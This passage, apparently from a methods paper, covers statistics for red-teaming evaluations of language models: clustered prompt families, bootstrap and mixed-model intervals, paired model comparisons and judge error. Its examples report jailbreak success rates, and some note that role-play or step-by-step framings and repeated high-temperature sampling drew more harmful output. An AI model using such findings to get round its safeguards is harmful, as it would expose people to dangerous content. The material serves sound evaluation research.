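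Model A's data show how much this could matter. If families 1 and 2 were really one family, families 3 and 4 another, and so on down the table, there would be ten families of 50 attempts. The standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.0 points, and the t interval would widen to 0.6%–23.4%. This is close to the worst case because the table lists families in order of A's success counts, so each merged pair has similar counts. Merging random pairs would, on average, leave the standard error about the same.

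Some analyses ignore visible relations between test items. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of 95 real software vulnerabilities each of ten models could find. The best model found 65, and its published Wilson interval of 58.5% to 76.9% treats the 95 as independent. But they came from only eight code repositories, and the median model found 81% of those in JavaScript and 31% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues label the interval as a description of these results, and it may be reasonable for that purpose, but it is probably too narrow for vulnerabilities in new repositories.

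A prompt can also belong to two families. The MLCommons jailbreak prompts combine a seed request with an attack, so two prompts may share either one. To account for both, an evaluator can compute the variance with seeds as families, add the variance with attacks as families, and subtract the variance with each seed–attack combination as its own family. The subtraction keeps variation within combinations from being counted twice. With only eleven attacks, the attack part of the estimate would be imprecise.

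When nobody has labeled the families, Llewellyn and colleagues infer them from the wording:

1. Turn each prompt's meaning into numbers (an embedding).
2. Draw a number of clusters from a prior centered on about half the number of prompts, and group the most similar prompts into that many clusters.
3. Give each cluster one success probability with a uniform prior, and update it with the cluster's results.
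4. Average the cluster probabilities, giving every cluster equal weight.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, and weight each repetition by how well its clusters explain the results.

Prompts are grouped by wording alone for any given number of clusters, and the models' results affect only how many clusters there are. Llewellyn and colleagues took 36 to 64 prompts from each of four Garak attack sets and ran each prompt 25 times on each of two small models. Their method gave held-out results a log probability 20 to 450 units higher than methods that ignored clusters. Human-labeled clusters usually did about as well or better, but they did worse on the set that asks for terminal control codes, where it is less clear which prompts are independent.

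Llewellyn and colleagues' intervals were narrower than the naive Wald intervals in all sixteen comparisons (four attack sets, two models and two kinds of embedding), although one might expect a correction for dependence to widen them. For terminal control codes on Mamba-2.8B, the naive interval was 22% to 40%, and the clustered one was 24% to 28%. The two intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty. The naive interval is based on how much the 58 prompts differ from each other, so it estimates how far the rate would move with new prompts, though it wrongly treats the prompts as independent. Llewellyn and colleagues average over the clusters they find and do not treat them as a sample from a larger population, so their interval reflects only the noise in each cluster's rate and uncertainty about the number of clusters.

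The published intervals for the version without clusters are harder to explain. If all 58 prompts share one success probability, 1,450 runs with a 31% success rate should give an interval of about 29% to 33%, but the published one is 31% to 31%. The uniform prior is another concern for safety tests, because it pulls low rates upward. For prompts that lead a model to invent JavaScript packages, Mamba's raw rate was 4%, but the estimate was 7% when every prompt formed its own cluster and 5% with inferred clusters.

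An evaluator who wants an interval for new families can still treat the inferred clusters as families in any of the methods designed for that purpose. Repeating the analysis with several plausible groupings would show how much the result depends on the grouping.

### Errors that the judge repeats

All of these models treat the judge's labels as correct. If the judge misses a share a of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share b of failed ones, the expected success rate is

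p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

MLCommons found error rates of 16.4% and 37.9% for its automated judge. With those error rates, a true rate of 12% would appear as about 43%. A clustering correction would widen the interval around 43%.

Judges' errors often cluster too. A judge that can't read a cipher may mislabel every response in a cipher family. This raises the estimated ρ and widens the interval, but the interval may still miss the true rate. Human labels for a random sample of responses from every family would show whether the errors differ between families and help correct them.

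Ford and colleagues handled disagreement between human raters by including a separate effect for each rater and each prompt. Nine people rated each of 2,904 responses in English, and another nine rated the same number in Mexican Spanish. Treating all the ratings as independent would count every response nine times. The rater effects let the model separate a strict rater's tendency to give higher scores from the harm in the responses. The model can't detect a mistake that all nine raters make. The comparison between languages also depends on the two panels being equally strict, because no rater took part in both.

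Simecek and colleagues used one language model to judge all ten tested models. The judge came from the same vendor as several of the tested models, and no human audited its verdicts. The researchers hid the tested models' identities from the judge but acknowledge that it might still favor reports written in its own family's style. A second judge from another vendor would help reveal such a preference, though both judges may make the same mistakes.

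### Cluster-robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Several methods avoid most of these assumptions by using the differences between families directly. A cluster-robust standard error starts from each family's residual, the difference between its observed and expected count. For outcome j in family i, with mᵢ attempts, this is eᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − mᵢp̂ⱼ. The covariance of two estimated rates is

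Cov(p̂ⱼ, p̂ₖ) = K / [(K − 1)n²] · Σ eᵢⱼeᵢₖ

where the sum runs over the K families. When j and k are the same outcome, this is the variance formula used earlier to fit the moment interval, and it gives A a standard error of 3.51 points. Adding up the errors within a family before multiplying them keeps whatever correlation the attempts have. Each outcome can have its own amount of clustering, full and partial compliance can rise together, and runs can sit inside prompts, provided that the families at the top are independent.

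For an average rate or score with a few dozen families or more, this method is usually better than the Dirichlet-multinomial because it gives an interval with fewer assumptions. The Dirichlet-multinomial is more useful when the evaluator needs the probability of a particular result, such as no successes in a new family, or when successes are so few that the estimate has to use information from a prior or an earlier test.

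The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling:

1. Draw K families at random from the K in the test, with replacement, and keep all of each family's attempts.
2. Compute the rate from the drawn families.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates.

For model A, the percentiles are about 5.8% and 19.1%. The interval extends further above 12% than below it because some resamples include family 20 two or three times. The standard deviation of the resampled rates is 3.42 points, slightly lower than the cluster-robust figure because the bootstrap omits the factor K/(K − 1).

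The bootstrap is most useful for quantities with no simple variance formula, such as a median, a ratio, or the share of prompts that break within sixteen attempts. Simecek and colleagues used it to test whether a short security briefing helped models find vulnerabilities. Across 950 pairs of model and vulnerability, the model found the vulnerability in 514 pairs with the briefing and 493 without. Resampling whole vulnerabilities gave an interval of −6 to 47 for the difference of 21, so the effect could have been zero. If they had resampled the 950 pairs separately, a vulnerability that was hard for all ten models would have counted as ten independent results.

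The bootstrap's coverage falls when there are few families, as the tests with ten math templates showed. Its resamples also can't include a kind of family that was missing from the original test. If no attack succeeds, every resample has a success rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

### Quasi-binomial scaling

The quasi-binomial method keeps the binomial formula and multiplies its variance by a factor estimated from the data. The evaluator compares each family's squared deviation with its binomial variance, adds up the ratios, and divides by the degrees of freedom:

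φ = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (xᵢ − mᵢp̂)² / [mᵢp̂(1 − p̂)]

If the attempts are independent, φ is close to 1. For A, φ is 292/(19 × 2.64), or 5.82, the same variance ratio that first showed the overdispersion. Multiplying the binomial standard error of 1.45 points by √5.82 gives 3.51 points. When all families have the same size, this standard error is algebraically identical to the cluster-robust one.

The methods differ when family sizes vary, because the quasi-binomial method inflates the variance of every family's count by the same factor, while clustering inflates it more in larger families. In the earlier example of ten families of 5 attempts and ten of 45, with a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 for the small families and 9.8 for the large ones, so φ would be about 5.8 on average. The pooled rate depends mostly on the large families, so its correct design effect is 9, and the quasi-binomial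 standard error would be about 20% too small. A beta-binomial would describe the variance of both groups correctly if they had the same ρ.

Quasi-binomial scaling is best for families of equal size, particularly when the evaluator also wants to estimate the effects of variables such as prompt language or length. Most statistics packages can apply the scaling in a regression, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With three or more labels, using a single φ again assumes that all outcomes cluster equally. Because the method doesn't specify a full probability distribution, evaluators can't use it to predict how many families will have no successes.

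### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model, like the beta-binomial, gives each family its own success probability, but it describes the variation in log-odds:

1. Give family i the log-odds μ + uᵢ, where the family effects uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Convert the log-odds to a probability, and treat the family's attempts as independent with that probability.
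3. Estimate μ and σ from all the family counts, by maximum likelihood or with priors.
4. To get the average success rate, average the probabilities over the distribution of family effects.

An evaluator who skips the last step can get a badly wrong rate. In this model, a mean of 12% and a ρ of 0.2 correspond to μ = −2.68 and σ = 1.48. Converting μ alone back to a probability gives 6.4%, which is the success rate in the median family. The average rate is about twice that because a few vulnerable families raise it.

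With these values, the model predicts that 5.9 of the twenty families will have no successes, while the beta-binomial predicts 7.1. Model A has eight such families, which is consistent with either prediction. When there is only one level of clustering and one rate to estimate, the beta-binomial is simpler because its parameters give the average rate directly.

The advantage of mixed models is that an evaluator can add more effects. The evaluator can describe several levels of clustering with separate effects for families and for prompts within them, or overlapping groups with separate effects for prompts and raters. With three labels, each family can have two correlated effects, so partial and full compliance can rise together and vary by different amounts. The evaluator can also include attack type or analyze several language models at once.

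*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The framework arranges results as repeats within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Each group's estimate also draws on data from related groups, so the model pulls the estimate for a group with little data toward the average of the others. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this for evaluations with fewer than about 20 results, where ordinary t-tests are unreliable.

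One of their examples shows how weighting changes a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. Pooling all the tasks gives 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning tasks, whereas the hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains' rates.

Their argument that ordinary standard errors are too small is weaker in this example, because they compare one standard error with the model's 95% interval, which would be wider even if both methods agreed. The ordinary 95% interval for the coding tasks is 44% to 50%, almost the same as the model's 44% to 49%. A hierarchical model accounts only for the levels the evaluator includes. This one left out the subdomains and treated the tasks within a domain as independent, so it had no clustering within domains to correct for.

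Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler averages. According to NIST's summary, both gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy when the mixed model was well specified. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. Intervals that used repeated trials were wider, and those from averaging single question scores were the widest. The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and the fitted model offers some ways to check them.

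It also estimates how difficult each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the tested models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide. In a safety test, the same estimates could flag a supposedly harmful prompt that may be harmless because every model answers it.

### What remains after modeling difficulty

Three comparisons tested a beta-binomial distribution for the counts against a binomial one within a larger model. Luettgau and colleagues used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and setting. On most tasks, the agents either passed every time or failed every time. The beta-binomial model scored better than the binomial one on WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. The binomial model already included an effect for each task, so the beta-binomial's advantage came from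 variation that those effects didn't capture.

In their 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek used a Rasch model, a model from educational testing that predicts success from the difference between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. They added one beta-binomial parameter, κ, for extra variation between repeated runs. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a math competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

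Simecek and colleagues applied the same idea to their vulnerability data. For scanner i and vulnerability j, the model is

log-odds(pᵢⱼ) = a + θᵢ − δⱼ

where a is the log-odds that an average scanner finds an average vulnerability, θᵢ is the scanner's strength and δⱼ is the vulnerability's difficulty. Each scanner made four passes over each vulnerability. In the beta-binomial version, the number of successful passes has parameters κpᵢⱼ and κ(1 − pᵢⱼ). The table compares four versions by expected log predictive density, which estimates the log of the probability that a model would give to results left out of the fit. Higher is better.

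| Model of strength and difficulty | Binomial counts | Beta-binomial counts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rasch | −1924.1 | −1769.1 |
| Rasch with discrimination | −1879.5 | −1774.7 |

The plain binomial and beta-binomial Rasch models differ by 155, about seven times the standard error of 21, which is strong evidence against binomial counts. Adding discrimination parameters, which let vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong scanners from weak ones, improved the binomial model by 45 units but did not improve the beta-binomial. The extra parameters were therefore probably compensating for overdispersion in the binomial model.

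In these results, κ describes the variation left after the model accounts for difficulty. It doesn't measure ρ between prompt families, because difficulty is what makes families differ. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in half of all families and 40% of the time in the other half, and attempts within each family are independent. If the model included each family's difficulty, there would be no extra variation, and κ would be extremely large. But ρ between families would be 0.23, so an interval for new families would still need a large correction.

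A value of κ therefore can't replace α₀ in the design effect. Simecek and colleagues also describe κ backwards in one sentence, where they write that a smaller κ means that passes agree less than independent coin flips would. Their own conclusion from the comparison follows only if a smaller κ means that passes agree more. Passes may agree more because they depend on each other, or because a scanner is unusually good at one type of vulnerability, which a single strength parameter can't describe.

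## When the correction changes which model looks safer

Attacks from the same twenty prompt families succeeded in 12% of attempts against model A and 18% against model B. To decide whether the six-point gap shows that A is safer, the evaluators have to compare it with its standard error, which they could calculate in at least four ways.

The binomial formula treats all 1,000 attempts as independent. The variances of two independent rates add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.18 × 0.82/500), or 2.25 percentage points. The gap of 6 percentage points is 2.67 standard errors (z), which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, so A looks safer.

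A more careful evaluator might fit a Dirichlet-multinomial model to each model's counts separately. With two outcomes, this is the beta-binomial. The moment method gives B a ρ of 0.207, almost the same as A's 0.198. The standard error of B's rate is 4.22 points, compared with 3.51 for A, so the gap has a standard error of √(3.51² + 4.22²), or 5.49 points. Now z is 1.09, and the comparison is undecided.

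The evaluator could also run a paired comparison by subtracting A's count from B's within each family. The twenty differences have a mean of 1.5 successes and a variance of 8.26, so the standard error of the gap is √(8.26/20)/25, or 2.57 points. The 6-point gap is 2.33 standard errors, which exceeds the 2.09 required with 19 degrees of freedom, so A looks safer again.

The last calculation is for the fixed-benchmark target, so it applies only to these twenty families. It uses the variance within families, 0.0857 for A and 0.1185 for B, and gives a standard error of √((0.0857 + 0.1185)/500), or 2.02 points.

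| Method | Standard error of the gap | Test statistic | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Binomial | 2.25 points | z = 2.67 | 1.6 to 10.4 | A safer |
| Separate Dirichlet-multinomial fits | 5.49 points | z = 1.09 | −4.8 to 16.8 | Undecided |
| Paired by family | 2.57 points | t = 2.33 | 0.6 to 11.4 | A safer |
| Same twenty families only | 2.02 points | z = 2.97 | 2.0 to 10.0 | A safer on these families |

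An evaluator who replaced the binomial intervals with two separately corrected ones would withdraw the claim that A is safer, although the data support it. Separate fits would be right if A and B had faced different families, but they faced the same ones, so a claim about new families should use the paired result.

That result is fairly weak, however. Leaving out any one of six families (7, 8, 13, 15, 16 or 18) would bring the t statistic below its threshold. A permutation test, which does not assume normally distributed differences, gives a similar result. It compares the observed gap with the gaps produced by randomly swapping the two models' counts within each family. The counts differ in fifteen families, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible assignments, and 3.8% of them produce a gap of at least six points in either direction.

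A cruder paired method counts only which model did worse in each family. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, compares systems this way across 81 combinations of scenario and model, to hold scenario difficulty and model weakness constant. In the comparison of A and B, attacks succeeded more often against B in eleven families and against A in four. If each model were equally likely to do worse, a split at least this uneven would occur 12% of the time. The method ignores the size of the differences, which here are mostly larger in the families where B did worse.

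### Why pairing reduces the standard error

A and B tend to fail on the same families. The correlation between their twenty pairs of counts is 0.79. When both rates come from the same families, the variance of the gap is

Var(B − A) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B)

where r is that correlation. If the evaluators had happened to pick more vulnerable families, both rates would have risen, and most of the rise would have canceled out in the subtraction. The separate fits in effect set r to zero. With r at 0.79, the last term removes about 78% of the variance, and the standard error drops from 5.49 to 2.57 points. The correlation would have to be at least 0.74 for the paired test to find a difference between these two models.

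The paired standard error is close to the binomial one because the binomial formula makes two mistakes that nearly cancel. It ignores the clustering, which makes its standard error too small, and the pairing, which makes it too large. Suppose that two models have the same average rate and the same ρ, that their true family rates have correlation c, and that their outcomes are independent once those rates are fixed. The variance of the gap is then the binomial variance multiplied by

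1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρc

At c = 0, this is the ordinary design effect. At c = 1, it is 1 − ρ, so the binomial standard error is too large. The two mistakes cancel exactly at c = (m − 1)/m, which is 0.96 for families of 25. For A and B, the estimate of c is 0.92, which is higher than the correlation of 0.79 between the observed counts because chance variation within families weakens that correlation. If the models had failed on unrelated families, the binomial standard error would have been much too small.

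Pairing also makes additional attempts more useful. With 100 attempts per family instead of 25, the standard error from the separate fits would fall only from 5.49 to 5.20 points, because most of it comes from differences between families. The paired standard error would fall from 2.57 to 1.89 points, because pairing removes most of those differences and much of what remains is noise within families.

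Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found a similar pattern. In paired comparisons, generating different answers to the same question typically added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question could make small gaps detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems would need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the gap. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

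Wang also offers the rule of thumb that, on benchmarks where models answer each question once, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one model's score. For two models of equal accuracy, this implies a correlation of 0.5 between their results on a question. Safety evaluators should check the rule before using it, since developers may train two models against different attacks.

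A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show these correlations. A's 95% interval for new families is 4.7% to 19.3% and B's is 9.2% to 26.8%. They overlap heavily, so a reader who saw only the intervals would reasonably call the comparison undecided. Wang argues that, in general, no single set of error bars can work for all comparisons, because the measured difference between two similar models may have little noise while the difference between either of them and a third has much more. Publishing the gap with its own interval would solve the problem for one pair, while publishing the counts for every family would let readers calculate the gap and its interval for any pair.

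### The break-even correlation

Pairing is impossible when developers tested their models on different prompts, or when an automated attacker wrote new prompts for each model. Separate fits are then appropriate, and a reader can work out how much clustering would overturn a binomial result.

Suppose both models have families of m attempts and similar values of ρ. Clustering multiplies both variances by the design effect, so it divides z by the square root of the design effect. The result stops being significant when

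1 + (m − 1)ρ = (z/1.96)²

Solving for ρ gives the break-even value:

ρ* = [(z/1.96)² − 1] / (m − 1)

For A and B, (2.67/1.96)² is about 1.85, so ρ* is 0.85/24, or about 0.035. Both models have a ρ near 0.2, nearly six times as high. Even the median ρ of 0.034 between software repositories, one of the lowest values measured in capability benchmarks, would almost have been enough to make the difference between A and B non-significant.

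| Binomial z | Families of 5 | Families of 25 | Families of 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 0.157 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| 5 | never | 0.229 | 0.056 |

With z = 5 and families of five, the result stays significant at the 5% level however strong the clustering is. The design effect can't exceed the family size, so z can't fall below 5/√5, or 2.24. In general, an unpaired result stays significant at any ρ if its binomial z is above 1.96√m, where m is the family size. For families of 25, that threshold is 9.8.

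Enlarging the families raises z, but it does not raise the break-even value ρ* by much. If A and B kept their rates but had 100 attempts per family, z would double to 5.33, which most readers would consider beyond doubt, but ρ* would rise only from 0.035 to 0.065. Even with unlimited attempts per family, ρ* would not exceed 0.074.

When the two models have different values of ρ, the relevant comparison for ρ* is their average, weighted by each model's p(1 − p). The formula uses the normal threshold of 1.96, so it slightly overstates ρ* when there are few families. For two separate sets of twenty families, the t threshold is 2.02 and the break-even value for A and B falls to 0.031. The formula does not apply to paired comparisons, in which the correlation between the models matters as much as ρ.

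### Unequal families can reorder the models

When all families are the same size, correcting the variance does not change the rates, so A still ranks ahead of B, though the evaluator may no longer be confident in that order. (Fitting by maximum likelihood can shift the rates slightly.) When family sizes differ, a clustering model also changes the weight given to each family, which can change the order.

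Suppose the evaluators had written 200 variants for each of families 17 and 19, two of the four in which A did worse than B, and the success rates in every family had stayed the same. Pooling all 850 attempts per model would give A 179 successes (21.1%) and B 167 (19.6%), so B would look safer. The average of the twenty family rates would still be 12% for A and 18% for B. Weighting each family by its size divided by its design effect, as described earlier, would give 12.3% and 18.1% at a ρ of 0.2.

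The ranking reverses only because the pooled rates give two families almost half of the weight. In one comparison in Llewellyn and colleagues' tests, weighting the clusters equally also reversed the order of two small models. As with a single rate, pooling makes sense only if the extra variants reflect actual use. An evaluator who attributes a reversed ranking to "correcting for clustering" should say which of the two rates the ranking uses.

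### Modeling two models together

The simplest paired analysis uses the difference between the two models within each family and needs no statistical model of the counts. It assumes only that the families are independent of one another and allows any correlation between the two models. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. That could happen if two developers had each trained against the attacks that the other neglected. With many families of unequal size, the evaluator would also have to choose how to weight them, as when estimating a single rate.

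If A and B received the same prompts, an evaluator could model their outcomes jointly. Each prompt has one of four results: both models resist, only A fails, only B fails, or both fail. The evaluator could fit a Dirichlet-multinomial with these four outcomes to the counts from each family, then estimate the gap in failure rates as the share of prompts where only B fails minus the share where only A fails.

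The four-outcome model's single ρ is a serious limitation here because it forces the correlation between the two models' family counts to equal the correlation between their results on a single prompt. With success rates of 12% and 18%, the single-prompt correlation can't exceed 0.79, and it reaches 0.79 only if every prompt that breaks A also breaks B. But A had more successful attacks than B in four families, so some attacks must have broken only A, and the single-prompt correlation must be below 0.79. The family counts have a correlation of 0.79, so the model would understate the correlation between them and make the gap look less certain than it is.

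Bowyer and colleagues use a joint model without this restriction, though only for independent questions. Each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and succeeds if that score is above zero. They estimate the correlation between the two models' scores from the data, with a prior that favors positive values. In simulations with few questions, the non-Bayesian intervals for the gap covered the true value much too rarely, while the Bayesian ones did well. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the joint model for its narrower intervals, but they consider two separate Bayesian fits a reasonable alternative because these are easier to implement. With clustered prompts, separate fits can lose most of the information about the gap, as the example of A and B shows.

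To extend the joint model to families, an evaluator can use a logistic mixed model with a family-by-model term. For model j in family i,

log-odds(pᵢⱼ) = μⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is model j's general level, uᵢ is the vulnerability that both models share in family i, and vᵢⱼ is any extra weakness of model j in that family. The shared term uᵢ produces the correlation, and the family-by-model term vᵢⱼ lets the gap between A and B vary across families.

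Software will fit the model without this last term, so it is easy to leave out. Leaving it out assumes that the gap (in log-odds) is the same in every family, so new families would add no uncertainty about it. In the version of the model that works with rates instead of log-odds, the omission lowers the standard error of the gap between A and B from 2.57 to 2.03 points, almost exactly the figure for the same twenty families. The evaluator would then be reporting a fixed-benchmark result as a result for new prompts.

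After removing the noise within families, the true gap between A and B has a mean of 6 points across families and an estimated standard deviation of about 7. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, A would be the weaker model in about one family in five. B would be the better choice for a customer whose users mostly send prompts from those families.

To compare more than two language models, evaluators can fit a single mixed model instead of running many separate tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the language models as fixed effects and the questions and clusters as random effects, and shows that Miller's paired and clustered standard errors for two models are special cases of this approach. In a comparison of six models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the analysis changed which claims about their ranking the data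 supported. The paper also includes, as a warning, a first attempt at the mixed model that specified the random effects wrongly.

### Real leaderboards

The same calculations work on a safety leaderboard. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tested five models on requests for dangerous biomedical information. They wrote 24 scenarios and turned each into 20 prompts, with five wordings for each of four kinds of framing (such as role play or an academic document). They counted an attack as successful if the response contained detailed technical content. They treated the 20 prompts for a scenario as one family, computed intervals by resampling whole scenarios, and compared the models in pairs with a permutation test. They then applied Holm's correction, which raises the p-values to allow for the ten comparisons.

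The table shows the four pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, with the safer model first in each pair. The binomial z comes from the published counts, and the separate clustered z comes from the widths of each model's published intervals.

| Pair | Gap | Binomial z | Separate clustered z | Paired 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.3 points | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 to 21.0 | 0.036 |
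| GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.2 points | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 to 25.6 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.5 points | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 to 24.0 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max | 14.8 points | 4.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 to 23.3 | 0.022 |

Under the binomial formula, every gap is at least 3.9 standard errors wide, and the order of the five models looks certain. After the correction for clustering, three of the four gaps are still significant, but the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek is not. With pairing, that comparison is borderline. Its bootstrap interval just excludes zero, but the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.056. This is the largest p-value in its set and Holm's correction left it unchanged, so the test would have missed the 5% threshold even without Holm's correction. A percentile bootstrap with only 24 scenarios also tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow,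 so the comparison is best called undecided.

Pairing helped less here than for A and B because the models' weaknesses overlapped less. The published intervals imply correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 between neighboring models' scenario rates, and values of ρ between about 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.36 for Gemini, with a median of 0.19. These ρ values are evidence that real families of safety prompts can cluster as strongly as the invented ones in the running example. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the weighted average ρ of about 0.19 exceeds the ρ* of 0.16, so the formula correctly predicts that the unpaired comparison loses significance.

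These intervals allow for new scenarios but not for new framings. Gemini disclosed details in about a third of its responses or slightly more under all four framings, whereas DeepSeek's rate ranged from 19% under role play, where it was the safer of the two, to 68% when the prompt broke the task into steps. If an evaluator treated the four framings as the families, the gap of 12.5 points would have a standard error of about 10 points, with only three degrees of freedom. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their intervals as reflecting variation across the benchmark's scenarios, not across all possible misuse.

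On the programming leaderboard of Zhou and colleagues, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs of models were statistically unresolved, and the clustering correction made no difference to that count. An ordinary binomial test on the 495 runs per model separates the same three pairs. The other 12 gaps were small, between 0.6 and 5.5 points. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the unresolved pairs to their use of correct intervals, and warn that pooled binomial intervals would appear to separate models that the data can't distinguish.

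Zhou and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, in which each resample contained the same problems for all models. If they had instead calculated each model's clustered interval separately and then compared them, none of the 15 pairs would have differed significantly. The largest gap, 8.3 points between Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus, would have been only 1.6 standard errors. The binomial and paired tests therefore agree, while the separate correction shows no significant difference, much as for A and B. The paired analysis also gives an interval for each model's rank. These intervals span two to four positions for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 14th throughout.

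In *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed nine models' published scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs. These gaps, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, are each between 2.2 and 2.4 binomial standard errors wide, so each passes the 5% threshold without the correction. Clustering did not affect the result. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas reconstructed the answers to the 14,042 questions as independent and ran unpaired tests.

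Chandrahas argues that a paired analysis of the real answers could only reduce the number of nonsignificant gaps, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. This would follow if the questions were independent. But if questions on the same subject cluster, and models differ in which subjects they do badly on, some of the significant gaps could become nonsignificant.

Some leaderboards can distinguish most of their models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 accounting tasks, using paired differences and a correction for multiple tests. It found significant differences for 34 of the 36 pairs, and the two exceptions were between models adjacent in the ranking. But a stable ranking does not show that the data distinguish every pair, because its uncertainty may be understated, as Buran and Čadek found for agents.

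An undecided comparison does not show that two models are equally safe, either. Under the separate fits for A and B, B's rate could be anywhere from 5 points lower than A's to 17 points higher. To claim equality, an evaluator has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests with a paired design.

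### When the measurements differ

All these calculations assume that the two rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates violate this assumption, and that no confidence interval can fix the problem. In their view, the underlying quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and the reported rates must be valid measurements of those quantities.

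Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of the first condition with a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The new attack had a success rate of 89%, and the older one, GCG, had 31%. But for the new attack, the researchers had sampled 392 responses per prompt, eight at each of 49 settings, and picked the one that looked most harmful. For GCG they generated one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to ranking two medical treatments by two-year survival under one and three-year survival under the other.

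They also tested repetition alone, sending 160 undisguised harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one harmful response for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the elaborate jailbreak added.

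The second condition can fail even if both models face the same prompts and the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly but makes different mistakes on each. It catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The measured success rates are therefore 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. With 500 independent attempts per model, this 14-point gap would be 4.5 standard errors wide, and a larger test would make the false conclusion that the first model is safer look more certain.

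Such a judge could easily produce the gap between A and B. If the true rate were 12% for both models, it would only need to count about 7% of the failed attacks on B as successes and make no mistakes on A. (The running example excludes this by assuming a perfect judge.) Pairing would not help, because the error affects B in every family and so remains after subtraction. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often labeled one safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. They recommend that evaluators report the judge's accuracy separately for each model tested and correct for large differences.

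Small changes in the judge's instructions can also reverse a ranking. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model label six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 versions of its instructions. All versions used the same definition of harm, and the responses did not change. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. It remained the least safe of the six and MiniMax M2 remained the safest, but models in the middle changed places. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% versus 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% versus 16.8%). Zhang did not compare the labels with human ones, so the results don't establish which version is more accurate.

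Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran the prompts from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models and scored every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate somewhat more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points. Scoring had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, and they call the difference suggestive because the sample is small. One scoring method marked 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, so they left it out of the rankings. Under the other four, the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same positions, but a model fine-tuned for finance, which ranked in the middle on average, moved across nine positions.

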